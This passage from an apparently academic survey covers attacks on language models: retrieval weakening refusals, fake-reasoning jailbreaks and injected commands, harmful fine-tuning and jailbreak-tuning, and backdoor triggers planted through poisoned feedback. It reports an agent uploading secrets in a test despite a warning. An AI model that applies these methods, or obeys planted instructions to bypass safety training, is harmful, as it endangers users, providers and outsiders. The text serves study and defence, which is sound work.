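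A model that reliably separated data from instructions would protect the victim when an outsider plants the instructions. It would do little to stop a user who plants them in a file, since that user could type the same instructions as a message. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes one attempt at this separation, which trains a model to read a marked block of data without carrying out any instructions inside it. The evaluation measures how often the model follows instructions planted in documents and tool results.

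To stop such a user, the provider needs safety training that still works when the model is answering from documents. It can also close the user's account or take down the custom chatbot. Vetting the collection only makes sense when an honest operator, rather than the attacker, runs it. A filter that checks the finished answer can help in either case, because forbidden content looks much the same whoever planted the document.

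### Refusals weaken even when the documents are harmless

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested how retrieval affects a model's safety when nobody has planted anything in the retrieved text. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five paragraphs from the English Wikipedia that best matched each question. An automated classifier judged the answers.

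Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, and the share of unsafe answers rose sharply. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. That model gave unsafe answers in seven of the study's 16 risk categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it.

Harmful paragraphs account for only a little of this. About 5% of the retrieved sets included one, often an account of famous historical malware. When all five paragraphs were safe, Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without retrieval to 11.4% with safe paragraphs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Gemma 7B appeared to become slightly safer, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so it was probably bad at the task rather than safer.

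An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that had come from safe paragraphs. Some models had put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. Others had added material from their training, although the researchers had told them to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training is a poor match for the task, since developers mostly design it for questions without documents, while a model in a RAG system has to combine and summarise sources. They call for research on the mechanism.

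These results show that a model can stop refusing a user's harmful questions even when the retrieved documents contain no jailbreak or other instructions. The model has not mistaken the documents for commands, so training it to ignore instructions in retrieved text would not fix this.

They also show that the 2024 experiments lacked a control in which the same systems ran with harmless files. The experiments compared a planted collection with no collection at all, so some of the increase may have come from retrieval itself. That part was probably small, since safe paragraphs never raised a model's rate by more than 15 percentage points, while Pandora raised GPT-3.5's by 61.

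Wang and colleagues recorded success rates of 23% to 57% for Llama 2 7B when they asked their questions directly. This looks odd because An and colleagues found that the chat version of that model gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions without retrieval. The questions and the scoring differed, and Wang and colleagues may have used a version without safety training. Their model is a poor test of a jailbreak because it already answered over half the forbidden questions about chemicals without one.

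### Why ready-made jailbreaks often failed with retrieval

An and colleagues found that a less safe system can still resist some jailbreaks. They tested two automated methods that search for an adversarial suffix, a string added to a request to make a model comply. For Llama 3 8B, they chose 50 harmful questions that the model had refused both with and without documents. Many of the suffixes they found without retrieval worked in that setting, but most failed once the system added documents.

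This is probably because the search fits a suffix to a particular input, and the documents change that input. Suffixes made of readable words carried over slightly better than unreadable ones. An and colleagues then ran the search with the retrieved documents already in place. This helped, but the success rate still fell when they tried the suffixes on the working system. The retriever treated each suffix as part of the question and fetched different documents, so the model no longer received the input the suffix was fitted to.

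The fragility of ready-made suffixes gives a RAG system little protection. The same model that resisted most of them gave more unsafe answers to plain harmful questions. A company that tested its RAG system only with suffixes found on the bare model could easily overestimate its safety.

### Text that sounds like someone else

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a passage's style can outweigh its label. They use this finding to explain how text gains authority it shouldn't have, and they call the model's mistake role confusion.

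Ye and colleagues' main test exploits the fact that a reasoning model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers, and then acts on its conclusions. They added fake reasoning to a user's message, written in the target model's style and concluding that a forbidden request was allowed. They tried this with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks had succeeded at most 4% of the time. The fake reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of the models and 17% to 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the models do not seem to have evaluated the argument.

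In this experiment, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, as mentioned earlier, after another model reworded the fake reasoning but kept its argument. These figures therefore apply to jailbreaks that a user types into a chat, not to instructions hidden in web pages.

To see how the models represented the text internally, the researchers built probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state and estimates which role the text has for the model. They trained the probes on identical passages under different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. For each token t, a word or piece of a word, the score for reasoning is

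CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h_t)

where h_t is the model's internal state at that token and CoT stands for chain of thought. In a sample conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning averaged 85% with the correct labels and 83% with no labels. It still averaged 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as the user's. In the jailbreak tests, the fake reasoning averaged 79%, higher than the model's real reasoning at 68%. After rewording, it averaged 29%.

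Ye and colleagues also tested the version in which an outsider plants the text. They asked agents to summarise Wikipedia pages in which they had hidden a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The attack succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on most models, but 26% of the time on one small open model. When the page also contained fake reasoning that justified the upload, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%.

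In a published transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands, and the agent had noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but it went ahead anyway. This comes closer than either 2024 study to showing both failures in one attack. The probes also detected both, with the command scoring 51% as user text and the fake reasoning scoring 84% as reasoning. However, the test skipped retrieval, since the researchers put the text in pages that the agent was told to read.

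### Whether injection and jailbreaking have a common cause

Role confusion is one possible explanation for both failures. A command on a web page gains the user's authority because it sounds like the user, and fake reasoning gets past a refusal because it sounds like a decision the model has already made. Ye and colleagues also tested the same upload command with different introductory text. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the command scored lowest as user text to 70% where it scored highest. This is good evidence that attacks using someone else's authority share a cause.

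Many jailbreaks don't imitate a more trusted role. The grandmother story both comes from the user and sounds like the user, so a model that identified the speaker perfectly could still comply. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that jailbreaking is broader than the role-imitating cases they study. Role confusion also has trouble explaining the harmless Wikipedia paragraphs, which imitate neither a user nor the model's reasoning. PoisonedRAG doesn't need role confusion either, because a model can correctly identify a passage as a retrieved document and still rely on its claims.

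Role confusion also doesn't fully determine whether an attack succeeds in the cases it does cover. About 30% of the attempts that scored highest as user text failed, and some fake reasoning still worked after rewording. Ye and colleagues probed four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so whether larger models represent roles the same way is still unknown.

Later work complicates the claim that the models fail to recognise where text comes from. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports that probes could tell instructions from data in a model's internal state even after the researchers reversed the formatting that usually distinguishes them. The best score was 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model might represent a passage as data and still follow the instructions in it. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, so this result doesn't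 refute role confusion.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the role probes to detect injections. The adapted probes scored from 0.63 to 0.82 on the same scale across two models, which is better than guessing but too weak to rely on alone. They measured resemblance to system text rather than user text, so the study did not directly replicate the original finding.

Even a model that never confused roles could be vulnerable if an attacker got text into a trusted role. Willison's *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* describes research from August 2026 on the encrypted blocks of reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to customers. The researchers got instructions into one model's genuine reasoning, then passed the encrypted block to another model, which was much more likely to follow those instructions than ones from elsewhere. The text was correctly labelled, so checking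 labels more carefully would not have helped. After the researchers reported the problem, they could no longer carry out the attacks.

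## Harmful fine-tuning through public interfaces

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes or weakens a safety-trained model's refusals. Unlike planted documents and injected instructions, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and several companies sell it as a service.

### What the customer buys

Most customers fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as sorting support tickets into their company's own categories or always writing in its house style. Google Cloud recommends fine-tuning to customers who have about a hundred or more labelled examples and a task that prompting alone doesn't handle well.

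OpenAI divides fine-tuning into four steps. The customer writes example prompts with the answers they want, uploads the file, starts a training job on a chosen model, and tests the result. The provider runs the training on its own computers, keeps the weights, and gives the customer an address to send requests to. Microsoft states that the customer cannot download the tuned version of a model it hosts in this way, and that nobody else can use it. Everyone else continues to get the original model.

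Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write out what the training does. Each example i consists of a system prompt sᵢ, a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. Starting from the original weights θ, training looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the adjusted model gives the target answer, given the system prompt and the message. The sum shrinks as the model gets better at reproducing the customer's answers. It has no term for the refusals that the model learned earlier, so they remain only if the examples happen not to disturb them or the provider adds something to protect them.

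In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a scoring rule, the model generates answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. "Training data" is therefore a slightly narrow name for this access point, because the customer may also control the rule for scoring answers.

### Why the usual names fit badly

Qi and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as jailbreaking the model, and the result is the same as that of a jailbreak. But the input can be an ordinary question, because the attack took place earlier, during training.

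Poisoning also fits badly, because no outsider has slipped anything into the training set. An authorised customer supplies the data through a channel built for the purpose and knows exactly what is in it. If anyone is deceived, it is the provider, which runs the training and would have refused if it had understood the customer's aim. The customer has permission to upload examples but not to remove the model's refusals. The file is therefore poisoned only from the provider's point of view, since the service has done what the customer paid for.

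Prompt injection is easier to rule out, because the attack involves no untrusted text that conflicts with anyone's instructions. NIST gives the attack its own name, "fine-tuning circumvention", instead of choosing one of the existing categories.

The attack also lasts longer than a jailbreak. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has to repeat the trick in each conversation, and the provider can train the next version of the model to resist it. A fine-tuned copy stays changed for as long as the provider hosts it.

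### Three customers and one training step

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals because the customer wants it to, because someone has tampered with the customer's data, or by accident. Qi and colleagues tested the deliberate and accidental cases on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

The researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the harmfulness rate, the share of answers that scored 5. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers that many developers have used to make models more helpful.

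| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
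| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

A customer who wanted to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals could do so by fine-tuning it on ten examples of bad answers, for less than $0.20. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the model had learned to comply in general rather than just memorising the ten answers. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe, so Qi and colleagues infer that the safety training had made only fairly superficial changes.

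These results are historical. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the company has changed its checks on training data since 2023. The results are still the clearest demonstration that a customer could use a public fine-tuning service to get the same effect as a jailbreak and make it last.

The attack mainly harms outsiders, if the customer uses the model's answers against them, and the provider, because the model now breaks the provider's rules on the provider's own computers.

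A customer may upload fine-tuning data that someone else has changed. Customers rarely write all their training examples themselves. They may buy them from a contractor, download a public set, or train on support conversations in which their own users wrote half the text. Anyone who supplies examples could alter them. If the customer then uploads the file in good faith, this is data poisoning in the ordinary sense, and the likely victims are the customer and its users.

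Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo so that its harmful behaviour depended on a planted trigger. The tuned model's harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the trigger and 4.2% without it, which is not far above the original model's 1.8%. A customer who checked the tuned model by asking it harmful questions would probably have judged it safe. The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could get into a company's data.

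**A customer with harmless data** can make a model more harmful without intending to. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, two datasets designed to make models more useful, raised the harmfulness rate of both models. Fine-tuning on conversations about images raised the rate from 0% to 18.8% in a version of Llama 2 with an added image reader. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Careless training settings made the loss of safety worse.

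Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, on both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a model into a study aid for high school students, trusts the provider's safety training and tests it only on schoolwork, so the students would discover the weakened refusals before the company did.

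This case has no attacker, so none of the three categories covers it. It still belongs in the comparison because the failure produces the same answers as an attack. An and colleagues found a similar failure in RAG systems, where harmless Wikipedia paragraphs were enough to weaken refusals.

| | Customer wants refusals gone | Someone tampered with the data | Harmless data, accidental loss |
|---|---|---|---|
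| Who intends the loss | The customer | The person who tampered | Nobody |
| Who is unaware of it | The provider | The customer and the provider | The customer and the provider |
| Who bears the damage | Outsiders and the provider | The customer and its users | The customer's users, and the customer if it is liable |
| Closest label | Jailbreak or poisoning, depending on which property counts | Data poisoning | None |

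The provider receives a file and runs a job in all three cases. If the file is openly harmful, the provider can rule out the accidental case, but it can't tell whether the customer wrote the harmful examples or failed to notice them. The provider can tell even less from a harmless file. Qi and colleagues warn that someone who knew about the accidental effect might produce it on purpose, and then only the customer's intention would distinguish an attack from a mistake.

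### Whether prompts and training exploit the same weakness

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) combined fine-tuning with jailbreaking. They trained models to comply with a particular jailbreak, then used that jailbreak on them. For comparison, they used the same jailbreaks on untuned models, and they fine-tuned models on harmful examples that contained no jailbreak.

They tested nine models through commercial services: five from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the mini version of each, and GPT-4), three from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Cost limited them to partial tests of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used two small open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, to study the effect of training settings.

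The score came from an existing benchmark, StrongREJECT, with 60 forbidden requests in six categories of harm. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. Scores run from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for the most useful one possible. They therefore measure how good the help is as well as whether the model helps, which Qi and colleagues' rate doesn't do directly.

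The jailbreaks generally had little effect on untuned models. Tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples alone gave a score of about 0.35. Using a jailbreak on a model tuned this way achieved only part of the effect of jailbreak-tuning. The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning came close to the maximum score on every model and was the most effective attack on nearly all of them. Newer models were sometimes easier to change than older ones. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more susceptible than 1.5 Flash.

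Jailbreak-tuning is hard to classify even among attacks of this kind. The attacker changes the training data and then also includes a jailbreak in the prompt. Because the model has learned to respond to that jailbreak, the jailbreak acts much like a backdoor trigger.

#### The correlation

Murphy and colleagues compared how well nine jailbreak prompts worked on the untuned model with how well they worked after jailbreak-tuning. Jailbreaks that were stronger as prompts tended to be stronger after training as well, and this correlation was consistent. It remained when the researchers left out the jailbreaks that had scored 0 as prompts, which is an important check because a score of 0 doesn't show how close a jailbreak came to working.

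This is some evidence that attacks on inputs and attacks on weights exploit a common weakness. If they do, Murphy and colleagues suggest, a provider could learn something about the risks of fine-tuning from prompt tests, which are much cheaper, and a defence developed for one kind of attack might help with the other. It would also mean that the categories "jailbreak" and "training attack" distinguish two ways of exploiting a partly shared weakness.

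The evidence is thin, though. Nine jailbreaks give at most nine data points for each model, and few of them had much effect on an untuned model, so only a handful of cases support the upper end of the trend. Murphy and colleagues also warn about this. Testing more models helps less than it might seem to, because each model is tested with the same nine jailbreaks.

The scoring may also account for part of the correlation. Some jailbreaks make a model answer in an unusual form that it handles badly. These would score low both before and after training because the answers were poor, even if prompts and training had nothing else in common. Separate correlations for the model's willingness to answer and the quality of its answers would help settle this.

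Even a strong correlation wouldn't make the two attacks interchangeable. Murphy and colleagues point out that a provider could completely solve prompt jailbreaks, and fine-tuning could still remove the model's refusals. Fine-tuning lets customers change the model itself, which chatbot users can't do by typing prompts.

#### How capable the tuned models remain

Jailbreak prompts often make a model's answers worse, so an attacker who gets past the refusal may get little of value. Murphy and colleagues used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check whether fine-tuning also made models perform worse. Three of the four OpenAI models they tested did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, but GPT-4.1 mini got worse with every kind of tuning.

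They conclude that releasing any model that can be fine-tuned amounts to "simultaneously releasing its evil twin", which is as capable as the original and will comply with any request. The MMLU results support the claim of equal capability for general knowledge, but they don't establish that the model keeps its full ability on dangerous tasks. A convincing answer to a forbidden request may also be wrong.

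The comparison with release also needs qualifying when the provider hosts the model. In a policy brief summarising the work of Qi and colleagues, the research institute Stanford HAI says only that fine-tuning interfaces bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. A gap remains because a provider that hosts the tuned copy can filter its answers or shut it down, while the maker of an open model can do neither to a copy someone has downloaded.

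### Which models customers can tune in late 2026

Customers can fine-tune fewer leading models than the research might suggest. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026, it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it also barred those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027.

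Customers' existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs. *Supervised fine-tuning*, from OpenAI, lists the method only for the GPT-4.1 family, so customers never got to train OpenAI's newest models on their own example answers through this service. OpenAI's notices give no reason for the closure, which may have more to do with demand or cost than with safety.

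Google, by contrast, is expanding access to fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, fine-tuning on example answers became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. As of 23 November, the notes listed no such option for the more capable Gemini 4 models, four of which Google had already released. Google also offers tuning on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning.

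Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models separately. In February 2026, it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* by davevoutila (2026), a Microsoft employee. By the middle of the year, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed two models for that method, o4-mini for any customer and GPT-5 by invitation only.

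Anthropic's models have been the least available for fine-tuning. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, as the only Claude model that customers could tune on Amazon's cloud. The other text models on the list were Amazon's Nova models and versions of Meta's Llama.

So the companies mostly keep their strongest models out of customers' training jobs, and Murphy and colleagues' results apply directly to models that are old or about to be retired. This limits what a malicious customer can get, but anyone with suitable hardware can still tune an open model without asking a provider.

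### What the safeguards can catch

Microsoft has published the most detailed account of its checks, *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, whose 2025 version covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Before training, software scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if the scan finds anything above a set severity. After training, Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds.

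OpenAI seems to make similar checks. In threads on its community forum between August and October 2025, customers complained that the company had rejected a training file as unsafe, or had failed a tuning job because the tuned model produced unsafe outputs. These are only thread titles, so they are weak evidence of how the checks work. Murphy and colleagues reported that OpenAI and Amazon screened customers' training data at the time of their tests and that Google's Vertex AI did not. Google's current overview of tuning describes its methods at length but does not mention screening, so it is unclear whether Google has since added it.

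Screening the data is most useful against openly harmful files, whether the customer wrote them or someone else tampered with them. How much it catches depends heavily on the filter. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran three general-purpose filters over 100 harmful examples, and the best flagged only 27% of the answers. GPT-4, given the usage policy and asked to judge, flagged every example. But screening can't prevent the accidental loss of refusals, because in those cases the file contains nothing harmful.

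Screening has a drawback for honest customers too, because the provider has to inspect data that may be private or commercially valuable. To limit this exposure, Microsoft runs the checks in a private workspace and stores only the verdict.

Testing the finished model is the better check for accidents because it measures the model's behaviour directly, whatever the cause. But Microsoft's four categories leave out malware and fraud, two of the areas where Qi and colleagues saw harmless training weaken refusals most. A company that tunes a model on its own harmless data would do well to test those areas itself. Plain test questions can also miss behaviour that depends on a planted trigger, as the difference between 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it showed.

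A provider can also mix examples of refusals into every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. For the model trained on Alpaca, 1,000 safety examples cut the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%, and 500 did slightly better. Every result was still well above the original model's rate. The method helped much more against deliberate harm than against accidental harm, which is surprising because an honest customer would have no reason to resist it.

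The most ambitious defence would be a model whose refusals survive any further training. Researchers have proposed many methods, but Murphy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none had proved robust. After experiments that included the image generator Stable Diffusion, Microsoft similarly concluded in February 2026 that fine-tuning on small amounts of data can shift a model's safety behaviour. The company added that safety training still reduces harmful output in many real deployments.

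Murphy and colleagues therefore want providers to plan for the safeguards to fail. Before opening a model to fine-tuning, a provider would have to show that the model could not cause severe harm even if it no longer refused any request. This would be easy to show for a weak model but harder for stronger ones, because the provider would need evidence of what the model cannot do, and evidence of what it normally refuses would not count.

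## Backdoor triggers that behave like adversarial suffixes

A string that makes a model drop its refusals may be a planted backdoor trigger or an adversarial suffix found by search, and the two can look the same in a transcript. Using an adversarial suffix is only a jailbreak. With a backdoor, planting the trigger is poisoning and using it later is a jailbreak, so the attack has two access points, as jailbreak-tuning does. An investigator has to know what happened during training to tell which attack was used.

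### Strings found by search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a search for universal suffixes, which work with any request. The search needs the model's weights, but the paper reports that some suffixes also worked on models whose weights the attacker could not see.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether suffixes found on one model work on others. Across 13 open models, they found that suffixes carried over unpredictably. Suffixes found on other models did not, on average, raise the share of harmful answers from versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling that had learned safety from preferences between answers. Even suffixes found directly on Llama 2 13B raised its share by only 4 percentage points. Models that had learned to refuse from example answers alone were much easier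 to break. All of these models are small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Meade and colleagues call the strings "adversarial triggers", although nobody planted them. Other researchers also use the word this way, so a paper with "trigger" in its title isn't necessarily about backdoors.

### A trigger planted through human feedback

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a string with the same effect as a universal suffix. They attacked safety training in which an annotator writes a prompt and marks the better of two answers. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

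The attacker is one of the annotators. In some harmful prompts they include a secret string, and for those prompts they mark the harmful answer as the better one. If r(p, x) is the reward for answer x to prompt p, the attacker wants both of these to hold:

r(p, harmful) < r(p, safe)

r(p + trigger, harmful) > r(p + trigger, safe)

A language model trained against such a reward model should refuse as usual but comply whenever the trigger appears, even with requests the attacker never wrote an example for.

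Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safe answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, its accuracy held up even when the researchers altered 10% of the data, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

Backdooring the language model itself required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. Rando and Tramèr explain that the attacker has less control in the second stage, where the model writes its own answers and the reward model judges them. They also assumed the provider would use the same prompts in both stages. One annotator in a large workforce would struggle to supply 5% of the data, so the attack is more plausible for a group of annotators or someone who can edit the finished dataset.

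The researchers tried seven trigger strings on the reward model, including a single character, and all of them worked. Because the choice of string hardly mattered, an attacker can plant an ordinary word. A search can only find strings that already work on the model, and these are often gibberish. Gibberish is still weak evidence that a string came from a search, because an attacker can plant gibberish too.

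### The 2024 competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a contest to find planted triggers, held with a conference on machine-learning security. The organisers trained five copies of Llama 2 7B to be harmless and planted a different universal trigger in each, using a high poisoning rate of 25% to make the backdoors strong. Teams received the models and had to submit one string for each. Each string had to be 5 to 15 tokens long and contain no instructions. The organisers then added it to every question in a private test set.

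A reward model trained on clean data scored the answers, with high scores for safe ones. For a set of questions D and a team's strings t₁ to t₅, the total was

Score = Σⱼ (1/|D|) · Σ_q r(q, LLMⱼ(q + tⱼ))

where the inner sum runs over the questions q in D. A lower total means more harmful answers. Twelve teams made valid submissions, and the table shows the two best.

| String added | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
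|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| Best team | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Second team | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |

Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers set a strong upper bound on how much harm a string can cause. The totals across all five models fit this conclusion, but the best team trailed the planted triggers overall only because of model 1. On the other four models, the team's strings totaled −26.4 and the planted triggers −25.7, so the team's strings did slightly more harm.

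On model 4, the best team's string and the planted trigger both removed the model's refusals, but they had no token in common. The team's string, which nobody had planted, clearly worked better. The second team found the planted trigger exactly and got the same score as the organisers. The leaderboard also lists another team at −6.0 on this model, although in their text the organisers count only one string that beat a planted trigger.

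This doesn't quite show that a natural weakness can match a planted one, because all five models were poisoned, and the poisoning may have made them easier to break with other strings too. In a preliminary test, random strings lowered the total from 12.6 to 4.2, so these models became less safe when almost anything followed the question. Running the same searches on a clean copy would have shown how much of this was due to the poisoning, but the competition didn't include one.

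The two best teams got close to several planted triggers by comparing the models with one another. All five had started from the same version of Llama 2, and the teams looked for tokens whose representation in one model was unusually different from that in the others. This comparison gives evidence about a string's origin, but it requires the weights of both the suspect model and a closely related one. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models. The winning string for model 4 came from a method closer to an ordinary suffix search, which looked for strings that made the model's usual refusal less likely.

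### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

An earlier competition, NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), measured separately whether a string worked and whether it was the one somebody had planted. It announced one track in which teams looked for the triggers of trojans (backdoors) and another in which they tried to get forbidden behaviour out of a model trained for safety.

The backdoors here were narrower than jailbreak backdoors. Each trigger was text that made the model produce one particular target text, such as a damaging computer command after an innocent sentence. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 targets. They gave the teams every target but only the triggers for 20 of them, which left 800 triggers to find.

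Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, define the two measures. Both use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how far two texts share the same wording. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, compares what the model wrote, Gᵢ, with the target, Tᵢ:

REASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ BLEU(Gᵢ, Tᵢ)

Recall compares strings with strings. For each true trigger y of a target, it takes the closest match among the team's submissions X and then averages over the set Y of true triggers:

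Recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ_y max_x BLEU(x, y)

REASR measures whether a string has the effect the attacker wanted, while recall measures whether the team found the attacker's own string. A team could score 1 on REASR and close to 0 on recall by finding new strings with the same effect.

On the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the winning team had a REASR of 0.987 but a recall of 0.167, about what guessing would achieve. Random sentences share some words with the true triggers by accident, and Maloyan and colleagues initially put their recall at 0.14 to 0.17, a range that includes the winner's score. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) later gave the baseline as 0.14.

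Tuning the suffix search improved recall only slightly. With its default settings, the search scored 0.068 on REASR and 0.109 on recall. The winners' tuned version raised REASR more than fourteenfold, but raised recall only to 0.167.

The winners, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), report part of the explanation in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. When they started their search at the planted triggers, it stayed there for only about 33% of them, and for 5.5% in a model from an earlier phase of the competition. For most planted triggers, then, a slightly different string worked better, so a search for the most effective string tends to move away from the planted one.

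Some of the strings found by searching probably worked because the model had been poisoned, even though nobody had planted them. Straznickas and colleagues noticed that a trigger planted for one target was a very good starting point when searching for a string that produced a different target, sometimes only one to three steps away. They suspect that planting many backdoors had connected them inside the model. If so, such a string doesn't fit the definition of a "backdoor" or an "adversarial suffix", because nobody chose it, but it might not have worked so readily if the model hadn't been poisoned.

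The same team entered the other track, which used a version of Llama 2 with safety training and no planted triggers. They point out that both tasks involve finding an input that produces a given output. The same kind of search was useful for both, so finding a string that works is not by itself a sign of a backdoor.

In the 2024 competition, one team found a planted trigger exactly and another almost exactly, while in 2023 nobody identified the intended triggers. The task was easier in 2024 because each model had a single, heavily trained trigger, the organisers had hinted at what the strings looked like, and the teams could compare five closely related models. In 2023 the teams had the original model for comparison, but the organisers had used extra training to make the triggers harder to find, which also frustrated the winners' attempts to work out what had changed. Maloyan suggests that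 the gap between finding a working string and finding the true trigger grows with model size, but this is a hypothesis, since the measurements come from the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

### Features and secret keys

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, give a theoretical reason to expect this difficulty. Working with image classifiers, they argue that a backdoor trigger is just another feature of the training data, and that it can't be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the attack or about how the data normally look.

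In one of their examples, they pasted hats onto some training pictures of cats without changing any labels, and the trained classifier then tended to classify anything with a hat as a cat. The altered pictures were plausible because cats do sometimes wear hats. The other example used unaltered training data. A large public image collection contains a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier trained on the collection label the picture "tennis ball". An attacker could use the hat and the ball in the same way, although only the hat's effect was created by an attack.

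Every defence therefore has to assume something. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal representations, and others that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can break it, as the hat breaks the assumption about size. Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature φ as

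s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with that feature, after training on exactly k examples that have it. A strong feature is one for which each further example changes the model a lot. They defend the assumption by arguing that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

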